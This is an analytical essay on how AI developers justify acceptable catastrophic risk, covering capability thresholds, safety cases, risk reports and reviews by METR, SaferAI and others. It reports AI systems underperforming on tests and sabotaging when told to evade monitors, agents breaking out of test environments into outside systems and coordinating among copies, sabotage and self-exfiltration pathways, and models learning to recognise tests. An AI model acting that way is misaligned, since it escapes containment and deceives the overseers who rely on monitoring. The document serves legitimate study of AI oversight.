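The template makes it easier to see where such an argument could fail. If the proxy tasks require a skill that an attacker could do without, a model could fail them all and still be dangerous. The tasks should therefore be no harder than the real attack. If they are easier, a model may solve them and still be unable to carry out the attack. OpenAI likewise says that some of its own tests can help rule out an ability, but that a model that passes them does not necessarily have it.

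People keep finding better tools and instructions for a model after its release, so OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do. But an inability argument needs an upper bound, so the developer has to leave a gap between the test score and the pass mark, and predict how far later improvements could close it.

The inability argument also stops working as models improve. In April 2025, OpenAI could still write that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe biological or cyber risks. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High for cyber. By September, its GPT-6 Astra had solved every task in a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known flaws, so that benchmark could no longer support a claim that the model was incapable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement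 Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both versions of its next model, GPT-6.2, Critical for cyber and High for biology and chemistry. Outside cyber, OpenAI can still argue that neither version is yet Critical, and that one of them, GPT-6.2 Sol, is below even the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

### Above the threshold: the safeguards are enough

When a model has the dangerous ability, its developer argues that safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI's framework lists claims that could support this conclusion, and the company must cover every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company released Astra, the first model it rated Critical. The table matches the paper's evidence to the framework's claims.

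| Claim | Evidence that OpenAI's framework suggests | What OpenAI reported for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Users cannot get the harmful help | How often red-teamers succeed with given resources | The model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests; its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent |
| Monitors stop misuse in time | How much misuse the monitors catch, and how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak | Classifiers, wider monitoring of high-risk accounts and a round-the-clock response programme |
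| Only trustworthy people have access | Gradual release to wider groups, with checks for abuse | Only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cyber work at first |
| The model will not cause the harm itself | Tests that tempt the model to misbehave | The model never attacked the decoy targets in one test; Sol tried to in 56 per cent of runs |

These results show that Astra's safeguards were better than Sol's. In the jailbreak tests, Sol failed to refuse 41 per cent of requests, and Astra failed to refuse 8.5 per cent. The results do not show that Astra's safeguards were good enough, because OpenAI's announcement gives no minimum refusal rate and does not connect Astra's refusal rate to any level of risk. OpenAI's framework calls for a pass mark for each safeguard, so the company may have set one internally. Clymer and colleagues' uplift model is one way to derive a pass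 mark.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the company released Astra on 3 September, reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When told to evade the monitors, Astra could underperform in tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI accepted this partly because other tests showed that Astra was less likely to break security rules on its own.

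The case also tests whether developers fix their safeguards in advance. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical and began to monitor the model whenever it used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company also applied its strictest security rules to work involving the model. Many tasks stopped until they met the new rules. The threshold therefore disrupted work and required substantial computing power, with monitoring alone using about a fifth as much as the work it covered.

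But OpenAI's framework of April 2025 specified no safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI had promised only to halt development until it had specified them. It paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. OpenAI therefore worked out much of what a Critical model required when it already had one and was preparing to release it. Koessler and colleagues expect a company's judgement to be least reliable at that point.

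A capability threshold also gives no protection if the developer underestimates the model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. The breach also occurred during testing, before the safeguards OpenAI requires for outside release would have applied.

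OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. It has also promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still uses the High and Critical levels.

### What the companies' policies contain

Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025. METR checked which of nine common elements each policy contained. Nine companies had capability thresholds; Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA did not. All twelve described safeguards for release, and eleven described security for the model's weights. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

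Only seven companies promised to bring out a model's full abilities during tests. Magic and xAI set thresholds without making this promise, which is a serious gap because a weak test could wrongly place a dangerous model below the threshold. However, METR recorded only whether each policy contains an element, not how well the company carries it out.

SaferAI graded the same twelve companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Its researchers drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion and gave a supporting quotation, their reasons and a suggested improvement for all 780 scores. Anthropic had the highest total, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the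 best of the twelve on every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Best of the twelve on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks. Many used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" to reserve the right to decide later on major steps like pausing development. This discretion is a more damaging finding than the low totals, because the main advantage of the approach is that companies fix the rules in advance.

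SaferAI took its criteria from Campos and colleagues' framework, which calls for an explicit risk tolerance, so a company that deliberately uses capability thresholds instead loses marks for its choice of method. The scores are also based on what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Analysing risk has the lowest figure in the last column, and the researchers suggest that the necessary practices may still be under development. This gives some support to companies that say they cannot yet estimate risk well.

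### A number that is not a risk limit

METR notes that xAI relies on quantitative benchmarks more than most of the other companies. xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, published in August 2025, set two conditions for releasing a system. The system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true.

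Neither figure is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. The limit on restricted queries applies to how well a safeguard works, which Campos and colleagues call a key control indicator, but xAI did not pair it with a level of danger. A weak model and a far more capable one could each answer 4 per cent of restricted queries, but the more capable model would create much more risk. Users can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 4 per cent chance of success (an invented figure), a user who tried 20 times would have about a 56 per cent chance of getting at least one answer.

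The limit on dishonesty is even harder to relate to harm. A system that lied in 49 per cent of the tests would have met it, and it is unclear from the number why 49 per cent would be safe but 51 per cent would not. Still, anyone with the same test questions could check whether xAI kept to these limits, which they could not do with a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

### The hidden risk tolerance

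SaferAI's main objection, that a capability threshold hides how much risk the company accepts, also applies when the company revises its policy. If a company raised its stated risk tolerance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, everyone could see that it was accepting more risk. Outsiders might not notice this if the company instead changed its description of adequate safeguards.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the related complaint that the framework is not much of a commitment, because its sections on safeguards generally do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

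Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that putting a number on the tolerable risk would not make the limit any more binding. If estimates of a risk span a factor of 250, as Righetti's do, a company could promise to keep the risk below 1 in 100,000 and nobody could tell whether it had. Outsiders can at least check a test score. The company can allow for its uncertainty about the risk by setting the capability threshold low and by treating doubtful cases as over it, as OpenAI has done.

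This is a good reason to use abilities to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but it doesn't justify leaving the strength of those safeguards undefined. Developers can measure that too, for example by timing how long expert attackers take to break the safeguards, as AISI does. A developer could publish the minimum time its safeguards must hold at each capability threshold. Outsiders could then see whether the company had met the minimum and whether the next version of the policy lowered it, though the minimum would not reveal the probability of a catastrophe.

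## The view that residual risk should be argued case by case

According to the third of the four views, nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and a developer should not claim that it can. It should explain in words why the residual risk is acceptable for a particular system in a particular setting, present its evidence, and let others try to find flaws in the argument. The developer may conclude that a disaster is "very unlikely" or that the risk is "low".

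### Why an argument might be better than a figure

Suppose a developer reports a 3 in a million chance per year that its model will secretly sabotage safety research and so cause a catastrophe. No such catastrophe has happened, so the developer must have multiplied several guesses instead of drawing on past cases. A reader who sees only the final figure can't tell whether it depends most on the guess about the model's ability to hide its intentions or the one about the quality of the monitoring. If the developer instead writes that its monitors would notice the sabotage because the model would have to try many times, a reviewer can ask whether one attempt might be enough.

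Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, expect many numerical methods from older industries to work poorly for systems as unpredictable as frontier AI. They also see a problem with calculating risk by multiplying probability by severity. An existential catastrophe would seem infinitely severe, so even a negligible chance of causing one would make a model's risk seem infinite too, and no model could then meet a numerical limit.

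These objections are strongest against a figure published alone. SaferAI's method also requires a developer to write down its scenarios and assumptions, so a reviewer can challenge those too. The problem of infinite severity does not arise if the limit refers to a specific number of deaths, such as 1,000. The main disagreement is about whether the last step, turning the guesses into a figure, adds information or only makes them look precise.

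### The BIG argument

The York researchers start from the setting in which people will use a system. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a safety case that is balanced, integrated and grounded. It weighs safety against other values, connects technical evidence to the social setting, and keeps to established practice such as starting from hazards. It joins four smaller arguments:

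| Argument | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Benefits, residual risk and limits on people's autonomy fall fairly on everyone affected |
| Whole system | The model, its hardware, its operators and its monitoring are together safe enough, even outside the intended conditions |
| Model built for one purpose | The model meets safety requirements that engineers derived from the system's hazards |
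| General-purpose model | Evaluations, audits and red-teaming support the claims about dangerous abilities and guardrails |

Unlike a limit on total risk, the ethics argument rules out arrangements in which some people bear risk but get none of the benefit.

A case built this way can still contain numbers. One of the York examples is a satellite that uses AI to spot wildfires. It could miss a fire or send crews to one that does not exist. The engineers derived requirements for the whole service from these two hazards. The service must identify 95 per cent of the active fires that the satellite images, place each within 200 metres of its true location, alert the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting, and raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

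The engineers could set those figures because they knew what the satellite was for. A developer that offers a chatbot to the public knows much less about how people will use it. Habli and colleagues observe that a general-purpose model can't produce harm on its own. A weapons attack, for example, also needs someone with motive and resources. They want developers to argue about those circumstances openly instead of including them in a description of the model's "capability".

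### Residual risk and ALARP in the York approach

Feakins and colleagues recommend a procedure in which the developer tries to eliminate each hazard, reduces the probability or severity of any it cannot eliminate, and documents each step. A "risk owner" decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it.

Their short example concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model learns about these from its training data, which contains too much text for the developer to remove every relevant fact. The developer trains the model on human ratings of its answers, but this is imperfect, so the developer also trains it to reason about its safety rules before answering. The risk owner then accepts the remaining risk, including the risk that training on human ratings can make the model more inclined to flatter its users.

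Under ALARP, an owner may stop reducing risk and release a system once the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This rule does not ease the problem of infinite severity, although Feakins and colleagues think it does, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. HSE applies ALARP only to risks below an upper limit. A developer that set no such limit, and argued only that further safeguards would cost too much, could defend a risk that HSE would call unacceptable.

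### What York finds wrong with earlier AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI developers call a system safe because they tested the finished model and found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. For the same reason, Feakins and colleagues criticise AISI researchers for proposing separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, when a decision at one stage changes the risks at the next. They also think that the more capable and opaque a model is, the more it matters that a careful organisation runs it, so they reject the suggestion that arguments from a company's safety culture matter only for less capable models.

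Another complaint is about which harms count. One influential framework covers only harm on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that scale, and who decides this.

Their worked example is a diagram in goal structuring notation, a standard way of drawing safety arguments. The top goal is that the frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two hazardous events: the model gives someone help with weapons of mass destruction, or it only appears to share its developer's aims (deceptive alignment). For each event, the developer argues that it has controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and attaches evidence to each.

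The example corrects the focus on the moment of release, but it is still a sketch because it covers only two of many possible hazardous events and draws its evidence from published research instead of tests of one system. The top goal also has no probability, so a reader can't tell how much residual risk it allows.

### Anthropic's policy and its Risk Reports

Anthropic began making written arguments about risk in stages. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) was the first, written as practice for duties the company might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Until then, that policy had come into force mainly for misuse by people. By February 2026, Anthropic had promised a sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities" to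 comply with its policy. This is evidence against the second view, because a company with capability thresholds found it hard to tell whether its model had crossed one.

Version 3 of the policy made these reports a regular requirement. The company now makes a periodic argument about the overall risk from its models, instead of relying on a list of if-then rules as first intended. The policy still has thresholds, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had just reworded two of them. The threshold for automated research now refers to doubling the rate of progress compared with research without AI. The one for new biological and chemical weapons concerns whether a model could substitute for scarce human expertise. Anthropic also changed its rules on redactions and on who reviews the reports, and each report now covers events up to about a month before publication.

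In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new weapons threshold a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other routes to a weapon. Mowshowitz also expects that if a seemingly harmless model crossed a threshold, the developer would reword the threshold or find a way to ignore the result. A policy that relies on argument makes this easier, because the company can always argue that the rule did not serve its purpose.

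### The misalignment argument of August 2026

The August report runs to 186 pages and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but it does not treat cyberattacks separately. The misalignment part is the most formal and concerns a model that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. The models in question are Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic keeps for internal use.

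Anthropic lists eight pathways. A model could do safety research badly on purpose, sabotage particular projects, hide back doors in code, or poison the training data of later models. It could copy itself to outside computers or run without permission inside the company. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

For these pathways, the report defines the risk by a formula:

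Risk = Σ (probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents)

The sum has three terms, for misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across a wide range of situations ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Anthropic fills in the formula with words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Would anyone prevent the harm? |
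|---|---|---|
| Known | It occurs, but the expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and limited to some contexts | Expected harm is low, with less confidence (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Three more claims support the table. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade oversight without leaving signs. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover the dangers well enough. Claim 8 is that there is little risk of a person or an AI deliberately building misalignment into a model.

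The evidence for Claim 1 comes from tests showing that the models are poor at complex reasoning that they do not write down, at leaving incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. For Claim 2, Anthropic argues that the misbehaviour it has seen mostly came from models trying too hard to finish a task.

Four considerations support Claim 3. Earlier models showed no pervasive misalignment. When researchers deliberately trained a model to be misaligned, the results were easy to notice. The new models' training seems unlikely to have produced pervasive misalignment, and their alignment tests did not find it. Anthropic judges that each consideration alone shows only that pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely".

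That step is valid if the four considerations are independent. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that a sceptic starts with even odds that the fault exists and each consideration cuts the odds to a third of what they were. The odds fall to 1 to 81, or a chance of about 1 per cent. But the first consideration holds only if Anthropic would have noticed the fault in earlier models, and the tests are also weaker evidence if a model can hide the fault. If Claim 1 is false, the chance may still be close to 50 per cent. Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims would then fail too.

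For most harm inside the company, Claim 5 relies on repetition. A misaligned model would probably make many attempts, many of them visible to monitors, and staff would catch at least one and respond. If monitors caught one attempt in ten at random (also an invented figure), they would have a 99.5 per cent chance of catching at least one of 50. But they would catch none if the model made every attempt in a blind spot. Mowshowitz adds that, for staff to catch an attempt, it has to look different from the everyday misbehaviour they already see and tolerate.

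Claim 6 is the weakest, and Anthropic says only "somewhat likely". It applies only if the company has already missed a serious fault across a wide range of situations. As Mowshowitz objects, a company so wrong about its model is unlikely to have prevented the harm. The last column of the table therefore has to be judged assuming the earlier estimates were wrong, just as a second safeguard helps only if it withstands whatever defeated the first.

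Anthropic openly states four limitations, each of which bears directly on a main claim. The models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. Dangerous abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. The models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. Misalignment limited to some contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Anthropic reasons that its claims together imply a "very low" risk, but it settled on "low" because its uncertainty had grown.

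### What "low" stands for

The report defines "pervasive", "severe" and other terms with care, but "low" comes without a probability. Two people can agree with every word and still disagree about the risk. In this invented example, both accept that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that someone is "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm:

| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
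| "Very unlikely" to exist | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| "Somewhat likely" to be prevented | 60% | 80% |
| **Chance that it exists and nobody prevents the harm** | **1 in 250** | **1 in 50,000** |

The two readers' risk estimates differ by a factor of 200. If society would tolerate a risk of 1 in 10,000, one reader should oppose the model's use and the other should allow it, but nothing in the report would alert them to the difference.

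The words used to describe risk also change slowly. Bowman and colleagues called the risk from models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April, it judged the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the label stayed at "very low" even though the risk had risen. Anthropic also said that errors in its processes showed that its standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

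The label finally changed in August. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). So evidence can change the verdict, but it is hard to predict from the report how much is needed. Proof of strong covert capabilities would invalidate most of the argument, but such capabilities are by definition hard to find.

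Claim 5 depends on staff noticing at least one attempt, but Anthropic's staff overlooked a break-in for about seven months when the model had no reason to hide it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. The company found the fourth, from January, only in August, while it was gathering transcripts for METR. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as bad, which is some reassurance that staff have not overlooked many such break-ins.

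The other finding is about safeguards that were not running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that classifiers against biological weapons did not cover these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. In a numerical case, the developer would set the filters' risk reduction factor to 1 for those chats and recalculate the risk. The result might be reassuring if contractors are much less likely than the public to attempt an attack. A developer arguing in words can make the same point, but has no fixed procedure for deciding how much to change the conclusion.

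### What outside reviewers found

Reviewers can find a risk conclusion poorly supported even when it is stated in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's February 2026 report concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew partly on non-public material, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In May, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the two had discussed.

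The reviewers and the company came closer to agreement on the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two organisations agreed more easily on a broad verdict than on whether a model had passed a particular threshold. Supporters of capability thresholds would predict the opposite, though a word as broad as "low" is also easier to agree on.

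The public can't check METR's reasoning in full. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside readers would especially want to see the argument there. The main advantage claimed for arguing case by case is that it exposes the reasoning, and redactions on this scale remove much of that advantage.

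The misalignment section had a lighter review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review, but it redacted nothing, and they did not change their conclusions at its request. A review based only on the report can find gaps in its argument but can't establish whether the tests behind Claim 1 were sound.

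### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI has applied the idea to an earlier stage, training, after its agents broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company says it should have to write structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. This partly addresses York's complaint that AI developers begin their safety cases too late. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

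Bu Shuqing (2026), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, sets out the details. The case has to cover three technical layers:

| Layer | What OpenAI expects |
|---|---|
| Alignment training | People and automated tools check the training data; agents find and repair tasks that a model could cheat on; staff track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour |
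| Containment | Several layers of security protect both the sandbox (the closed environment where the model runs) and the systems that host it; red teams keep attacking them; nobody can alter the records of what agents did |
| Monitoring | Monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour with few misses; staff have a fixed time to respond to priority alerts |

When the case is finished, a second person writes a dissent. This person looks for flaws in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety, and a head or vice-president of research, any of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is personally responsible for the safety case and the response to incidents, and OpenAI counts safety in performance reviews.

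Two of the rules apply after training begins. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must immediately start its plan for pausing every affected run. After a serious incident, researchers run experiments to find the cause, and OpenAI publishes the findings when the investigation ends.

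OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. They do not state how much risk a leader should accept before using the veto, so three leaders could apply three different standards. All of them also work for the company whose run they would be stopping. The automatic pause, however, does specify what would change the verdict. An unanswered alert triggers it, and anyone with access to the logs can verify that without first agreeing that the risk is no longer "low". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes containment and monitoring as parts of a wider set of safeguards that runs from research to public release.

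### Confirmation bias

People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised this objection to safety cases in 2011 and argued that engineers should instead try to show how a system could be unsafe. The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had largely assumed it was safe because the Nimrod had flown for some thirty years.

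Anthropic's Claim 3 relies partly on the same kind of evidence, since it counts good experience with earlier models in favour of the new ones. A long record is even weaker evidence in AI, where each model can do things the last one couldn't.

The York researchers acknowledge the danger but attribute it to poor practice. Feakins and colleagues call a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision "paper safety". They think engineers can avoid it by starting with hazards and gathering evidence of risk throughout development. They give the same answer to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who argues that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Habli and colleagues add a separate argument at critical points in the case, for example to justify the belief that the team found all the hazards.

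This reply describes how a good safety case would avoid the bias, but it offers little evidence that real ones do. Habli and colleagues also say that the method needs the right mindset, which a regulator can't easily inspect.

A more dependable remedy is to assign someone to argue the other side. Some AI researchers have proposed that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. A written opposing argument could still be useful. OpenAI's dissent has much the same purpose, though its value will depend on whether the writer can oppose a training run without harming their career. METR had more independence when it judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very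 low" verdict, although METR relied on Anthropic for unpublished material.

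## The view that the method cannot yet be applied to frontier AI

METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the evidence supported a "very low" risk, but both assumed that someone could judge the risk from the evidence. Holders of the fourth view reject this assumption because they think nobody understands the most capable systems well enough to show, in numbers or in words, that any set of safeguards brings the risk of catastrophe below a level society would tolerate. If they are right, the limit already rules out building the system.

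MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that the institute's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Someone who shares this view can still accept that classifiers and account checks make today's chatbots safer.

### A refinery engineer's argument

MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay from December 2025, argues in terms of risk limits that the method cannot yet be applied to frontier AI. Its author used to work in reliability engineering at ExxonMobil. The essay is part of a series in which writers speak for themselves, not for MIRI.

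Refinery engineers assign each danger a consequence class and a yearly probability rounded to a power of ten. According to the author, well-run American oil companies routinely accept a single source of risk if its yearly chance of killing one person is no more than about 1 in 10,000. That is roughly an average American's chance of dying in a car crash and matches the dam agencies' limit. Managers may accept a higher risk while they arrange repairs. If they cannot reduce a very high risk even temporarily, they may shut down the plant, though the author admits that companies try everything else first and often resort to motivated reasoning. For accidents that could kill hundreds of people, mature industries want several layers of protection. They do not begin an operation unless they are confident enough that it is safe.

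People sometimes accept much higher risks. NASA's limit for a crewed mission is a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew, but astronauts know the odds and choose to fly, while most of the people an AI catastrophe could kill haven't agreed to the risk.

The author takes human extinction as the worst credible outcome of AI, and uses the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts as its probability. The median was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. The author's own estimate is much higher.

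For comparison, the essay cites the Manhattan Project, where some scientists feared that a nuclear bomb might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and kill everyone. One of them, Arthur Compton, decided he would leave the project if the probability was higher than three in a million. The essay takes this story second-hand from the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.

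The author then estimates how far two measures would reduce the risk. An international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, might reduce it by a factor of 10 to 100. A massive investment in alignment research might reduce it by a further factor of 10. Applied to the survey's figures, these rough guesses give the following results:

| | If the inherent risk is 5% | If the inherent risk is 10% |
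|---|---|---|
| Reduction needed to reach three in a million | About 17,000 times | About 33,000 times |
| Residual risk after both measures | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Residual risk compared with Compton's limit | 17 to 170 times as high | 33 to 330 times as high |

The author concedes that even a worldwide ban would therefore leave the risk above Compton's limit. Restricting a new AI's contact with the world would be wise, but the author doubts it would reduce the risk by several powers of ten.

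The author acknowledges that the survey figure covers the whole field of AI, not one project in one year, and that the comparison leaves out AI's benefits. If, to use invented figures, a 5 per cent risk were spread evenly over 20 years and ten developers, each developer would create a risk of 2.5 in 10,000 a year, which is still about 80 times Compton's figure. Dividing the risk this way also makes it look smaller without reducing the total, and Compton's limit applied to the total chance of igniting the atmosphere.

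The 5 to 10 per cent figure also only summarises opinions, and even one expert's opinion can vary widely. In the signed version of *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues (2025) quote two estimates of extinction risk from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, one of 10 per cent within 20 years and another of more than 50 per cent.

The argument can hold despite a lot of this kind of uncertainty, just as a dam can be judged too risky when its whole range of risk estimates is above the limit. An estimate of 5 per cent would have to be about 17,000 times too high for the true risk to meet Compton's limit. But someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible, or easy to control, may put the risk below the limit, and no past cases show who is right.

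### Why it is harder to show that a risk is low

A rough estimate may be enough to show that a risk is far above a limit. Showing that it is below a very low limit is harder, because the argument for safety could itself be wrong:

P(catastrophe) = P(argument sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

Suppose a developer estimates in its safety case that the chance of extinction is 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the case contains a serious flaw. If it does, the risk is 5 per cent. With these invented figures, the overall risk is about 1 in 2,000, almost all of it from the possible flaw. To meet Compton's limit, the chance of a serious flaw would have to be below about 1 in 17,000, and few arguments about a new technology deserve that much confidence.

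The Manhattan Project's scientists had never set off a nuclear bomb, but they understood the physical laws involved well enough to calculate whether one would ignite the atmosphere. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model will behave, and the MIRI essay says one is unlikely within the next few years.

The author also worries about hidden failures. An evident failure, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, becomes obvious in normal use. A hidden failure, such as a flat spare tyre or an emergency valve stuck open, can go unnoticed until someone needs the part. Engineers find hidden failures by testing idle equipment. A hypothetical valve that has a 1 in 100 chance of sticking in any year and is tested once a year would have about a 1 in 200 chance of being stuck when needed. The gap in Anthropic's classifiers for contractors' chats was a hidden failure that a routine check could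 have found.

Routine checks may not work as well on the model itself. Developers test models in staged situations designed to elicit deception. If a model deceives, its developer has found an evident failure. Training the model to pass such tests may teach it to behave well, but it may instead teach the model to recognise the tests and hide its misbehaviour, turning an evident failure into a hidden one.

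### What safety engineers have to define first

Another argument for the fourth view comes from Long (2026), a member of the York research community, whose other members defend case-by-case safety arguments. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* argues that it is unclear how to apply safety engineering to highly capable AI, or whether it works for such systems at all. According to Long, anyone who tries soon encounters unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason and pursue goals.

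Engineers start by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. Long explains that they overlook risks they are responsible for if they draw it too narrowly, and have to deal with risks they can't control if they draw it too widely.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI intended its test runs to be independent, but its agents turned an internal tool for distributing software into a message board and shared their discoveries. *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty* (Autio, 2026) asks what "the agent" was in this case. It could have been the model's weights, one running copy, a copy with its tools and memory, or the whole group of communicating copies. A developer that tested each copy separately could miss a plan that only the group could carry out.

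Engineers also specify the conditions in which the system will operate, called its operational design domain, and argue only that it is safe in those conditions. Skorburg's *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026) describes how Waymo's self-driving taxis started with safety drivers in suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and the weather was reliably sunny. By June 2026, the taxis had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

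Companies have released general-purpose agents without such narrow limits on where they operate. Even if a developer sets limits, a capable agent may not stay within them. OpenAI's agents found ways out of an environment designed to isolate them from the internet. A taxi may meet unexpected conditions, but it does not try to leave Phoenix. Skorburg is more optimistic about the near future and thinks today's agents are too unreliable for a sudden AI takeover.

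The engineers' remaining task is to define failure. Long notes that definitions of harm vary, and that safety engineers usually consider harm from a system's intended use rather than from deliberate misuse. A dam has failed when it no longer holds back the reservoir, but it is less clear whether an agent has failed if it completes a task by a method its user would have forbidden, or persuades the user to want something else.

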